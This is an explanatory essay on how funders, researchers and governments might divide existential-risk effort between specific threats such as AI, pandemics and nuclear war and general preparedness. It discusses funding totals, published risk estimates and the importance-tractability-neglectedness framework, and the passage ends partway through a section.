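# Where to invest in existential-risk work: dividing effort between specific risks and general preparedness

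## The choice: who invests in existential-risk work, and in what

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose one, and an engineered pathogen or an AI system that nobody could control might too. Researchers, governments and charitable funders try to lower such risks, but none has the time or money to work on every threat at once. They must decide how much effort to put into stopping particular dangers and how much into preparations that would help in almost any disaster, including one nobody has foreseen.

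### What the terms cover

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's description of one of its funds, gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Such a pandemic would be existential only if it killed everyone or if the survivors could never rebuild. People use the term loosely, however. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, drew on conversations with two specialists for its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014). Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that some people applied the term even to financial crises. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute said that some definitions included the Second World War.

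The reason for distinguishing the two terms comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Open Philanthropy reprints. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would rule out any human future in that time. Anyone who agrees with Parfit will place a high value on even a small cut in the chance of extinction. Some philosophers disagree because they think it is not bad to prevent future people from existing. In their view, a war with a few survivors is nearly as bad as a war with none, and measures that save lives in a recoverable disaster become more important.

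Systemic risk arises from how connected systems fail together, rather than from a single hazard. In a power grid, for example, when one overloaded line drops out, its load moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. If the failure spreads far enough, water pumps, fuel stations, hospitals and telephone networks lose power within hours or days, and each of those losses makes it harder to restart the grid. The first line might have failed because of a storm, a cyberattack or a fallen tree. Protecting it against any one of these leaves most of the danger in place, because other causes can still start a failure that spreads through the same connections. Most blackouts are neither existential nor global. A systemic failure becomes a global catastrophe only if it crosses borders and lasts long enough to interrupt food, medicine and trade.

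The remaining two terms describe kinds of work. Concentrated mitigation targets one named risk or a narrow class of risks. In an asteroid programme, for example, astronomers search for objects that cross the Earth's orbit, calculate their paths, and plan how to deflect any that threaten a collision, none of which would help against a virus. Systemic preparedness is the capacity to absorb, respond to and recover from many kinds of shock. One example is a national food reserve, because an asteroid impact, a large volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a breakdown in trade could each leave a country without enough to eat. The reserve helps only after prevention has failed, as part of the response and resilience layers of defence.

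Some work is near the boundary. A stockpile of good masks helps against almost any airborne disease, natural or engineered, but not against a failed harvest. By the definitions above, it is a fairly broad form of concentrated mitigation.

### What each actor has to give

Researchers allocate years of work, which are hard to divide. A virologist cannot usefully spend a tenth of each week on orbital mechanics, and retraining takes years. Funders allocate grants, which they can split among dozens of teams and decline to renew. Governments allocate budgets, usually far larger than any foundation's, and also make rules. A foundation can pay for a study of dangerous laboratory work, but only a government can ban the work or require a power company to keep spare transformers.

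Even if all three agreed on the size of every risk, their best choices could differ, partly because they answer to different people. Open Philanthropy argued in 2014 that governments and companies may lack the incentive to deal with unlikely disasters whose harm would fall on everyone. A country that pays to deflect an asteroid protects all the others, even if they pay nothing. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, made a similar point in Ben Smith's interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). He thought philanthropy was best suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack the support of a majority of voters or a market.

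Elected governments face the opposite pressure. Baum told Open Philanthropy that preparations for global catastrophe win support more easily when they also help in smaller, more common disasters such as hurricanes and droughts. A food reserve would help in those disasters, but research on controlling advanced AI mostly would not. A minister might therefore do best to fund the reserve, and a foundation to fund the research. This division works only if governments take up the general work. If a foundation leaves food reserves to a state that has neglected them, nobody will be funding them.

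The actors also depend on one another, because a grant achieves little without trained specialists to hire, and few specialists can work in a field that has no salaries. Whether money or specialists are scarce varies a good deal from risk to risk.

### Where philanthropic money goes now

Coefficient Giving grew out of the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It now also moves money for other donors, who supplied over $200 million in 2025 (Stanford PACS, 2026). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its totals for two risks. The AI column covers technical safety research, security, and "fieldbuilding", which means drawing people into the field and training them.

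| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | more than $150 million so far |

In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million to the AI portfolio, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Biosecurity funding has grown at a similar pace, but AI received five to six times as much in both 2024 and 2025, and the gap in dollars doubled between those years. The 2026 figures cannot be compared in the same way because one is a forecast for the full year and the other is a count to date.

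These sums are only part of the organisation's giving, which Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put at over $1 billion for 2025. AI and biosecurity together made up about two fifths of that at most. Global health has taken the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's own giving so far, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. But the balance is shifting towards AI, which would make up about half of the $2 billion that Smith reported Coefficient was on track to give in 2026.

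Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the growth in its AI grants. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. The second is that many new donations may be coming, and organisations can use them well only if they have already had time to hire and plan. The head of the programme is uncertain about the AI forecast but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI develops slowly. The second reason applies to any field that expects new donors, and Coefficient Giving is also expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare.

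Nobody publishes a comparable recent total for nuclear risk, and the sums that funders have announced are far smaller. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced awards to seven organisations. Carnegie also leads a group of funders, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* gives the consortium's size as $10.2 million over two years. In January, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced the consortium's first round, which gave $5.44 million to 12 projects. These awards and the 2025 grants total about $8.6 million, but the same foundations also make other grants, so the full amount is higher. Carnegie describes itself as the largest remaining philanthropic funder of nuclear work, and it has given just over $160 million in four decades,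 not adjusted for inflation, which is less than half of what Coefficient committed to AI in one month.

Nuclear funding seems to have been larger in the past. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question from the early 2020s, quotes yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map database: $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. These second-hand figures deserve some caution, and the 2021 total may have been incomplete when it was copied. But the decline began before the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field, and for some years no one replaced it. According to *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, the Future Fund, a charity that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had planned to give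 about $10 million a year until FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy chose to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity and did not step in.

The consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the members awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in proposals they thought promising, or about 8%. These figures may overstate the unmet need, since promising proposals are unproven and applicants may ask for more than they need. By contrast, Coefficient Giving writes that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth is limited mainly by a shortage of staff. Given these accounts, a researcher might reasonably move towards AI, where salaries are available, and a small donor towards nuclear policy.

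Work across risks is the hardest to measure. In 2014 Open Philanthropy found a handful of small organisations devoted to catastrophic risk in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. Coefficient Giving's present fund for work outside its AI and biosecurity programmes has since made over 250 grants worth more than $400 million in total, though little can be inferred from that about spending in any one year. Coefficient says the fund supports academic research, careers and community building, including the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. It adds that its main concerns within catastrophic risk are AI and biotechnology.

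Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* gives yearly figures for a smaller fund, its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which granted $1.68 million in 2025, took in $8.25 million, and had about $7.5 million available in December. Founders Pledge contrasts the fund's "all-hazards approach" with funds that support only AI or only biosecurity work. In emergency planning, "all-hazards" refers to capacities needed in any disaster, such as shelter, communications and supplies, but the fund uses it to mean that it will consider a project on any hazard. Going by its own descriptions, seven of its ten grants, worth about $1 million, dealt wholly or largely with advanced AI, and most of the rest went to nuclear diplomacy and research. These may be excellent grants, and calmer relations between great powers would lower several risks at once, but none of the grants pays for food stores or a more robust grid.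 Counting all "cross-risk" funding as systemic preparedness would therefore overstate what philanthropy spends on it, perhaps by a wide margin.

### What the totals leave out

The AI figures understate the size of the whole field. They omit other donors, such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists among the funders of research on AI's threat to humanity. They also omit the safety teams inside AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, which according to Berger has "AI resilience" as one of its big areas. They may also omit grants for AI policy.

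In another respect, the same figures overstate annual spending, because they count money when it is promised and some commitments cover several years. Coefficient Giving mentions a three-year, $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI. Part of the billion dollars for 2026 will not be spent on salaries and computers until 2027 or later.

Government spending is a much larger omission, and it matters most for general preparedness. Taxpayers and utility companies, not foundations, usually pay for grain reserves, emergency services and grid repairs, so the near absence of these items from foundations' accounts does not prove that society neglects them. A funder cannot tell from philanthropic totals alone whether another dollar for preparedness would fill a gap or add a little to a large public budget.

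### The money that may be coming

All these sums could soon look small. Berger told Smith in September 2026 that wealth from AI companies might add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He was relying on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, this would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Donors who spent a tenth of that each year would give $37 billion, the low end of her range. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* gives the high end as $100 billion.

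Half of the condition now holds. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many of the company's employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027 and lowered the valuation it seeks from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported.

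The rate of giving is at least as uncertain as the listings. In the ABC News story, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". If donors gave away 5 per cent a year, roughly the minimum that American law requires of private foundations, Ransohoff's $370 billion would provide $18.5 billion a year. Whatever they give will be split among all the causes they favour. Some of them care most about extreme poverty or animals, and no one knows what share will go to existential risk.

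A further difficulty is that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field if the leading developers lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That may be true of AI safety, but pandemics, nuclear war and failed harvests would be as dangerous after a crash in AI shares as before it, and funding to address them would shrink at the same time.

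If the projection proves even half right, small changes in how the money is divided will move large sums. One per cent of $40 billion is $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient's cross-risk fund has given in total. In 2014 Open Philanthropy had no strong view on whether work on particular risks or work across them was likely to achieve more. Coefficient, its successor, has since put most of its catastrophic-risk money into AI and a good part of the rest into biosecurity. That concentration may be right, given how large and how near those two dangers may be, or it may leave general preparedness underfunded.

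## How large each risk is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Concentrating on AI and biosecurity, as Coefficient Giving does, is easiest to defend if those areas cover the largest risks. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so researchers estimate the probabilities indirectly, from the historical record, models of how a catastrophe might unfold, or the judgement of experts and skilled forecasters.

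### Where the probabilities come from

The historical record is most useful for natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which our species has survived for roughly 200,000 years. Statisticians have a shortcut for events that have never happened, called the rule of three. After n trials without the event, its probability per trial is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. If each year counts as a trial, the risk of natural extinction is below 3 in 200,000 a year, or about 0.15 per cent a century. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's methods, cite a looser limit of 1 in 14,000, which makes sense as a yearly rate. If the risk were that high, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been less than one in a million:

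(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.0000006

The reported best guess is lower still, at 0 to 0.05 per cent a century. These calculations assume a steady rate, and only a species that survived could make them. They also cover only extinction. The record is much weaker evidence about disasters from which farming societies could never recover, because such societies are only about 10,000 years old.

The same method gives almost no information about newer threats. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. No such catastrophe had occurred in the 77 years since 1945, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/77, or about 4 per cent a year. A risk that high would make a catastrophe about 95 per cent likely by 2100, so the limit excludes very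 little. Some participants used this rule. Others started from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a few set those aside because they happened during a world war. One team noted that the choice of starting point could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Participants also counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they had to guess how close each had come to war, and governments may be keeping others secret.

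A causal model breaks a catastrophe into steps. The analyst estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one such sequence for AI. A hazardous process begins and has serious effects in the real world. The harm spreads widely, people fail to stop it, it grows into a catastrophe for civilisation, and recovery proves impossible. The paper stresses that evidence for one step does not support the rest. For example, proof that an AI system could shut down a power grid would not show that engineers could never restart it.

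Sienicki and Sienicki do not give a probability of extinction, which is reasonable because the result would depend heavily on the chance assigned to each step. A six-step sequence has a 1.6 per cent chance of being completed if each step has a 50 per cent chance, but a 26 per cent chance if each step has an 80 per cent chance. Few people could say with confidence which figure is right for a step that nobody has observed. Even a low result would cover only one route to disaster, and there may be many others.

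Causal models are more useful for finding where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence of events, or which early signs would change an estimate. For *Conditional Trees*, a follow-up to the tournament, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three skilled forecasters, and used the interviews to write 75 forecasting questions whose answers should be informative about AI risk.

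The third approach is structured expert judgement. Organisers ask many people for estimates, show them one another's reasons and let them revise. This can correct misunderstandings and individual mistakes, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody has. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, earned that record on questions settled within about two years. It is not yet known whether the same skill helps with questions about 2100.

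### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

The best-known estimates are from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 6. This is one person's considered judgement, and others have reached very different totals. Cremer and Kemp cite the astronomer Martin Rees, who put the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at 1 in 2.

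From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the tournament made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, with payments for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100. The totals come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

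| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Only 13 experts on nuclear weapons answered the nuclear questions. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI.

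A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement compared the superforecasters' figures for particular risks with Ord's.

| Risk | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe, 2021 to 2120 | Superforecasters (2022): extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |

The two columns measure different things. Ord's figures also include permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, in which people survive, and they cover a slightly longer period. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, overlooks this difference when it treats Ord's total as a 16 per cent chance of extinction and calls it 16 times the superforecasters' figure. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, but nobody can say how much, because the tournament had no question about Ord's broader outcome.

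Both sets of figures are also several years old. Ord's book appeared at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT was released. The figures are best read as a record of what informed people believed at the time.

The estimates have weaknesses even as a record of opinion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general outlook on danger explains part of each answer. The makeup of the sample may also have affected the results. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters,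 and about half of the experts dropped out.

The wording of a question can also greatly change estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants because they were more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

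### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and covers only AI. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030.

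The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower here than in the tournament, which set it at about 800 million deaths. Here it meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A single very destructive hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 were only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

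The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) | 21.5% | 12% |
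| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 remained at 5 per cent or more. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm at 12 per cent and inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent. The largest falls were among the highest estimates. The experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, or the estimates may have had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish these explanations. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so different experts probably imagined different policies, and a funder cannot use the falls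 to estimate what a grant would achieve.

These figures are probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. Adding them together does not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because eighteen risks of at least 10 per cent each would total at least 180 per cent. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The outcomes are also probably correlated, because weak regulation or an advance in AI could make several of them more likely. The chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least as high as the largest single estimate, 21.5 per cent, but the study does not narrow it further.

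The estimates may be too high, because some experts nominated themselves and all of them rated risks in their own specialities, where they may be especially worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

### Disputed definitions and categories

All these estimates depend on how researchers define and classify the risks, and Cremer and Kemp object to both the definitions and the classifications. Ord defines existential risk in terms of humanity's potential, but nobody can identify threats to that potential without first deciding what it is. Ord would leave that question to a "Long Reflection" after humanity has reached safety, so until then researchers must choose which futures count as losses. Under an earlier definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a billion years of peaceful,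 equal life without much technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would reject that comparison. The definitions also don't specify how much potential must be lost, or how certain researchers must be that the loss is permanent.

Cremer and Kemp would separate the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of what makes a future good. The tournament shows that this can be done, since people can agree on whether the population has fallen below 5,000 without agreeing on humanity's purpose. But its definition of extinction excludes a world with 6,000 survivors and no prospect of recovery, which most people would want an estimate of existential risk to include.

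Cremer and Kemp's objection to the categories is more damaging for anyone who wants to rank risks. Researchers often separate existential risks from merely catastrophic ones, and direct risks from the "risk factors" that make them worse. Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody understands societies well enough to make these distinctions. They think the practice favours AI as a priority, because researchers cannot yet rule out speculative ways in which it might kill everyone, whereas far more data constrains claims about climate change. They would rather ask how much any process adds to the overall chance of extinction.

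They also criticise researchers for equating a risk with a hazard. Specialists in disaster risk also consider how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether the response could make things worse. A moderate volcanic eruption could do enormous damage if it disrupted critical infrastructure, but a list limited to supervolcanoes would omit it. Any table of percentages by hazard has the same problem. If a government at war released a pathogen that AI had helped to design, the deaths could be counted under war, pathogens or AI, and counting them under only one would understate the other two.

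### Are the estimates too unreliable to guide policy?

Cremer and Kemp's doubts about numerical estimates can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. An estimate should guide policy only if other people can test or reproduce it.
2. Nobody can test or reproduce estimates of existential risk, because they rest on personal judgement about events that have never happened.
3. Policy calculations multiply these estimates by enormous stakes, so small errors in probability can determine the answer.
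4. The calculations also depend on a view of what is valuable, which a number can hide.

If all four are true, the estimates should not guide policy. There is good evidence that nobody can test or reproduce them. The Forecasting Research Institute lists published estimates of existential or extinction risk from nuclear war over roughly a century that range from 0.005 to 1.58 per cent. The definitions differ somewhat, but that probably does not explain a 300-fold range.

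The premise that the stakes are enormous is also reasonable. Bostrom argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value (value multiplied by probability) than saving a billion lives, because so many people might live in the future. But if the possible loss is large enough, acting on almost any imaginable threat can have a high expected value, even when the threat is very unlikely. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical magical reward.

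The premise about values is also correct, but a funder can deal with it by stating its values. Two people could use the same forecasts and report different priorities if one cares equally about all deaths and the other cares mainly about extinction.

An estimate can be worth using before anyone has tested or reproduced it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement. They have no alternative when they cannot avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a funder wants to reduce the chance of extinction and believes that $1 million would remove the same fraction of the risk from pandemics as from nuclear war. If she gives the money to pandemic work, she is acting as though pandemics are the larger risk. She has made an estimate even if she never writes down a number,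 and leaving it unwritten makes it harder for other people to criticise.

Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle programme's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough judgement was far more useful than the official target. But the engineers knew the machine and answered after the accident, and nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

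The reply shows only that the funder's choice implies she thinks one risk is larger. It does not show that her choice implies a figure such as 3 per cent, or that anyone should trust Ord's figure or the tournament's. She might also use a rule that needs no single probability, such as avoiding the worst plausible outcome, but she would still have to decide what is plausible. Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold to keep "highly improbable" events from taking up the field's resources, but applying it also requires at least a rough estimate.

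Price also disagrees with Cremer and Kemp about Pascal's mugging. Price thinks the problem is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Cremer and Kemp reply that this argument relies on doubtful estimates and doesn't help with other speculative risks. They are right about the other risks. But even the superforecasters' estimate for AI is about 1 in 260, which would have to be too high by many orders of magnitude for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to hold.

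The estimates are therefore usable for rough comparisons, provided that the comparison does not depend on which source a funder happens to choose.

### Which rankings hold and which reverse

Estimates of the total risk vary most, from 1 per cent among superforecasters to about 17 per cent for Ord and 50 per cent for Rees, though their definitions differ. This uncertainty matters most to a government deciding how much to spend on existential risk overall. A foundation with a fixed budget needs to know how the risks compare, and the sources agree somewhat more on that.

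The estimates agree that human-made risks are larger in total than natural ones. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI is well above the best guess for extinction from natural causes, which is 0 to 0.05 per cent a century. Their 0.01 per cent for engineered pathogens, however, falls within that natural range.

AI also ranks first among the causes of extinction or existential catastrophe. Ord ranked it highest, and *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the participants did too. The superforecasters' agreement is more informative because few of them had links to effective altruism, where concern about AI is common. But Cremer and Kemp's worry about speculation still applies, since everyone who ranks AI first relies on steps that nobody has observed.

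Superforecasters and experts both saw nuclear weapons as a major source of catastrophe but a minor source of extinction. Among superforecasters, the median estimate for nuclear catastrophe was nearly half the median for catastrophe from all causes, while the median for nuclear extinction was about 7 per cent of the median for extinction from all causes. The corresponding shares for experts were 40 and 9 per cent. These shares are approximate because medians do not add up exactly. Anyone who gives substantial weight to disasters that humanity could survive should therefore rank nuclear war much higher than someone concerned only with extinction.

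Ord thought engineered pathogens 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war more than seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The difference in definitions might explain part of this disagreement if pathogens are more likely than nuclear war to cause a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, but neither source gives evidence that they are.

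The exact ranking of the AI risks in the Delphi study means little. The five with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Competitive dynamics was near the top under business as usual, but with mitigations its chance of catastrophe fell below that of environmental harm. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and concentration of power stayed in the leading group in both scenarios and were also among the five risks experts most often chose as a top concern.

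Philanthropic spending currently follows Ord's ranking, with AI first, biosecurity second and nuclear risk a distant third. Ord and the tournament both support putting AI first. The superforecasters' figures would not easily justify spending so much more on biosecurity than on nuclear risk, so a funder who favours biosecurity needs another reason, such as evidence that money achieves more there.

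## What one more unit of effort achieves: importance, tractability and neglectedness

A funder choosing where to send her next grant needs to know the marginal value of each option, which is the benefit of the next unit of money or effort, given what others already spend. Knowing the size of each risk is not enough, because a large risk may already attract nearly all the money that can help, while a smaller one attracts almost none.

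Marginal value is very hard to estimate directly for a disaster that has never happened, so many funders break it into three factors. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed this method around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later gave each factor an exact definition:

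- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When the funder multiplies the three factors, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that anything which cancels is irrelevant, and that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in a fantasy series. The algebra is correct, but the factors are easier to estimate than the whole, because forecasts give some idea of a problem's importance and budgets show how neglected it is.

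### Diminishing returns and a worked example

People usually take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of effort on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. Raising a field's funding from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as raising it from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar achieves a hundred times more in the smaller field. This is why neglectedness has as much weight in the formula as importance.

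Suppose that risk A adds 3 percentage points to the chance of extinction and receives $200 million, while risk B adds 1 point and receives $10 million. Doubling the resources for either would solve 10 per cent of it. With logarithmic returns, a grant removes this much risk:

size of the risk × 10% × log₂(1 + grant / current funding)

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 3 points | 1 point |
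| Current funding | $200 million | $10 million |
| Increase from another $1 million | 0.5% | 10% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| Risk removed | 0.0022 points | 0.0138 points |

The next dollar does more than six times as much good in B as in A, because B is a third as important but 20 times as neglected. This advantage shrinks as B's funding grows and disappears at about $67 million, where 1/67 roughly equals 3/200. Beyond that, the next dollar does more good in A.

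This result assumes that A and B are equally tractable. If doubling B's resources solved less than about 1.6 per cent of it, extra effort on A would achieve more. Even the 10 per cent figure is optimistic, since *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests 10 to 100 per cent for problems where progress is easy and only 1 per cent where it is slow. An error by a factor of seven in the size of either risk could also reverse the result, and Ord's broader estimate for engineered pathogens was 300 times the superforecasters'.

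### How good is the evidence for logarithmic returns?

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, pointed to American drug research, where the number of approved drugs has risen roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, though he accepted that it may have other causes too.

In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt explained why it might be common for each tenfold increase in effort to produce the same amount of progress. In a field where as many problems take 1 to 10 years of work as take 10 to 100, solving the harder group takes ten times as much work. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, both groups yield the same benefit. The argument fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others. It is also unreliable at the very beginning and end of a field's development, and many existential-risk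 fields are young.

Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones, as measured by the number of leading contributors. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so if they applied to both A and B, B would stay ahead until it was completely solved, at about $264 million. Few people would believe that forecast, so it is better to use either curve only for modest changes from present funding.

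Diminishing returns imply that a dollar spent on climate change now does less than it did when the field was small, but not that it does less than a dollar spent on some other, smaller problem, as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) makes the related point that returns curves differ in scale and shape, so the value of the next dollar can't be determined from spending alone. A very large problem may still have many good funding opportunities after billions of dollars have been spent on it.

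### Four cases where neglect can mislead

Some problems are neglected because nothing can be done about them. Physicists have speculated that empty space might be unstable, and that a region of it could collapse into a new state and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows how to prevent this. The exact formula gives the right answer because zero tractability makes the whole product zero, but rough scoring systems can give the wrong one.

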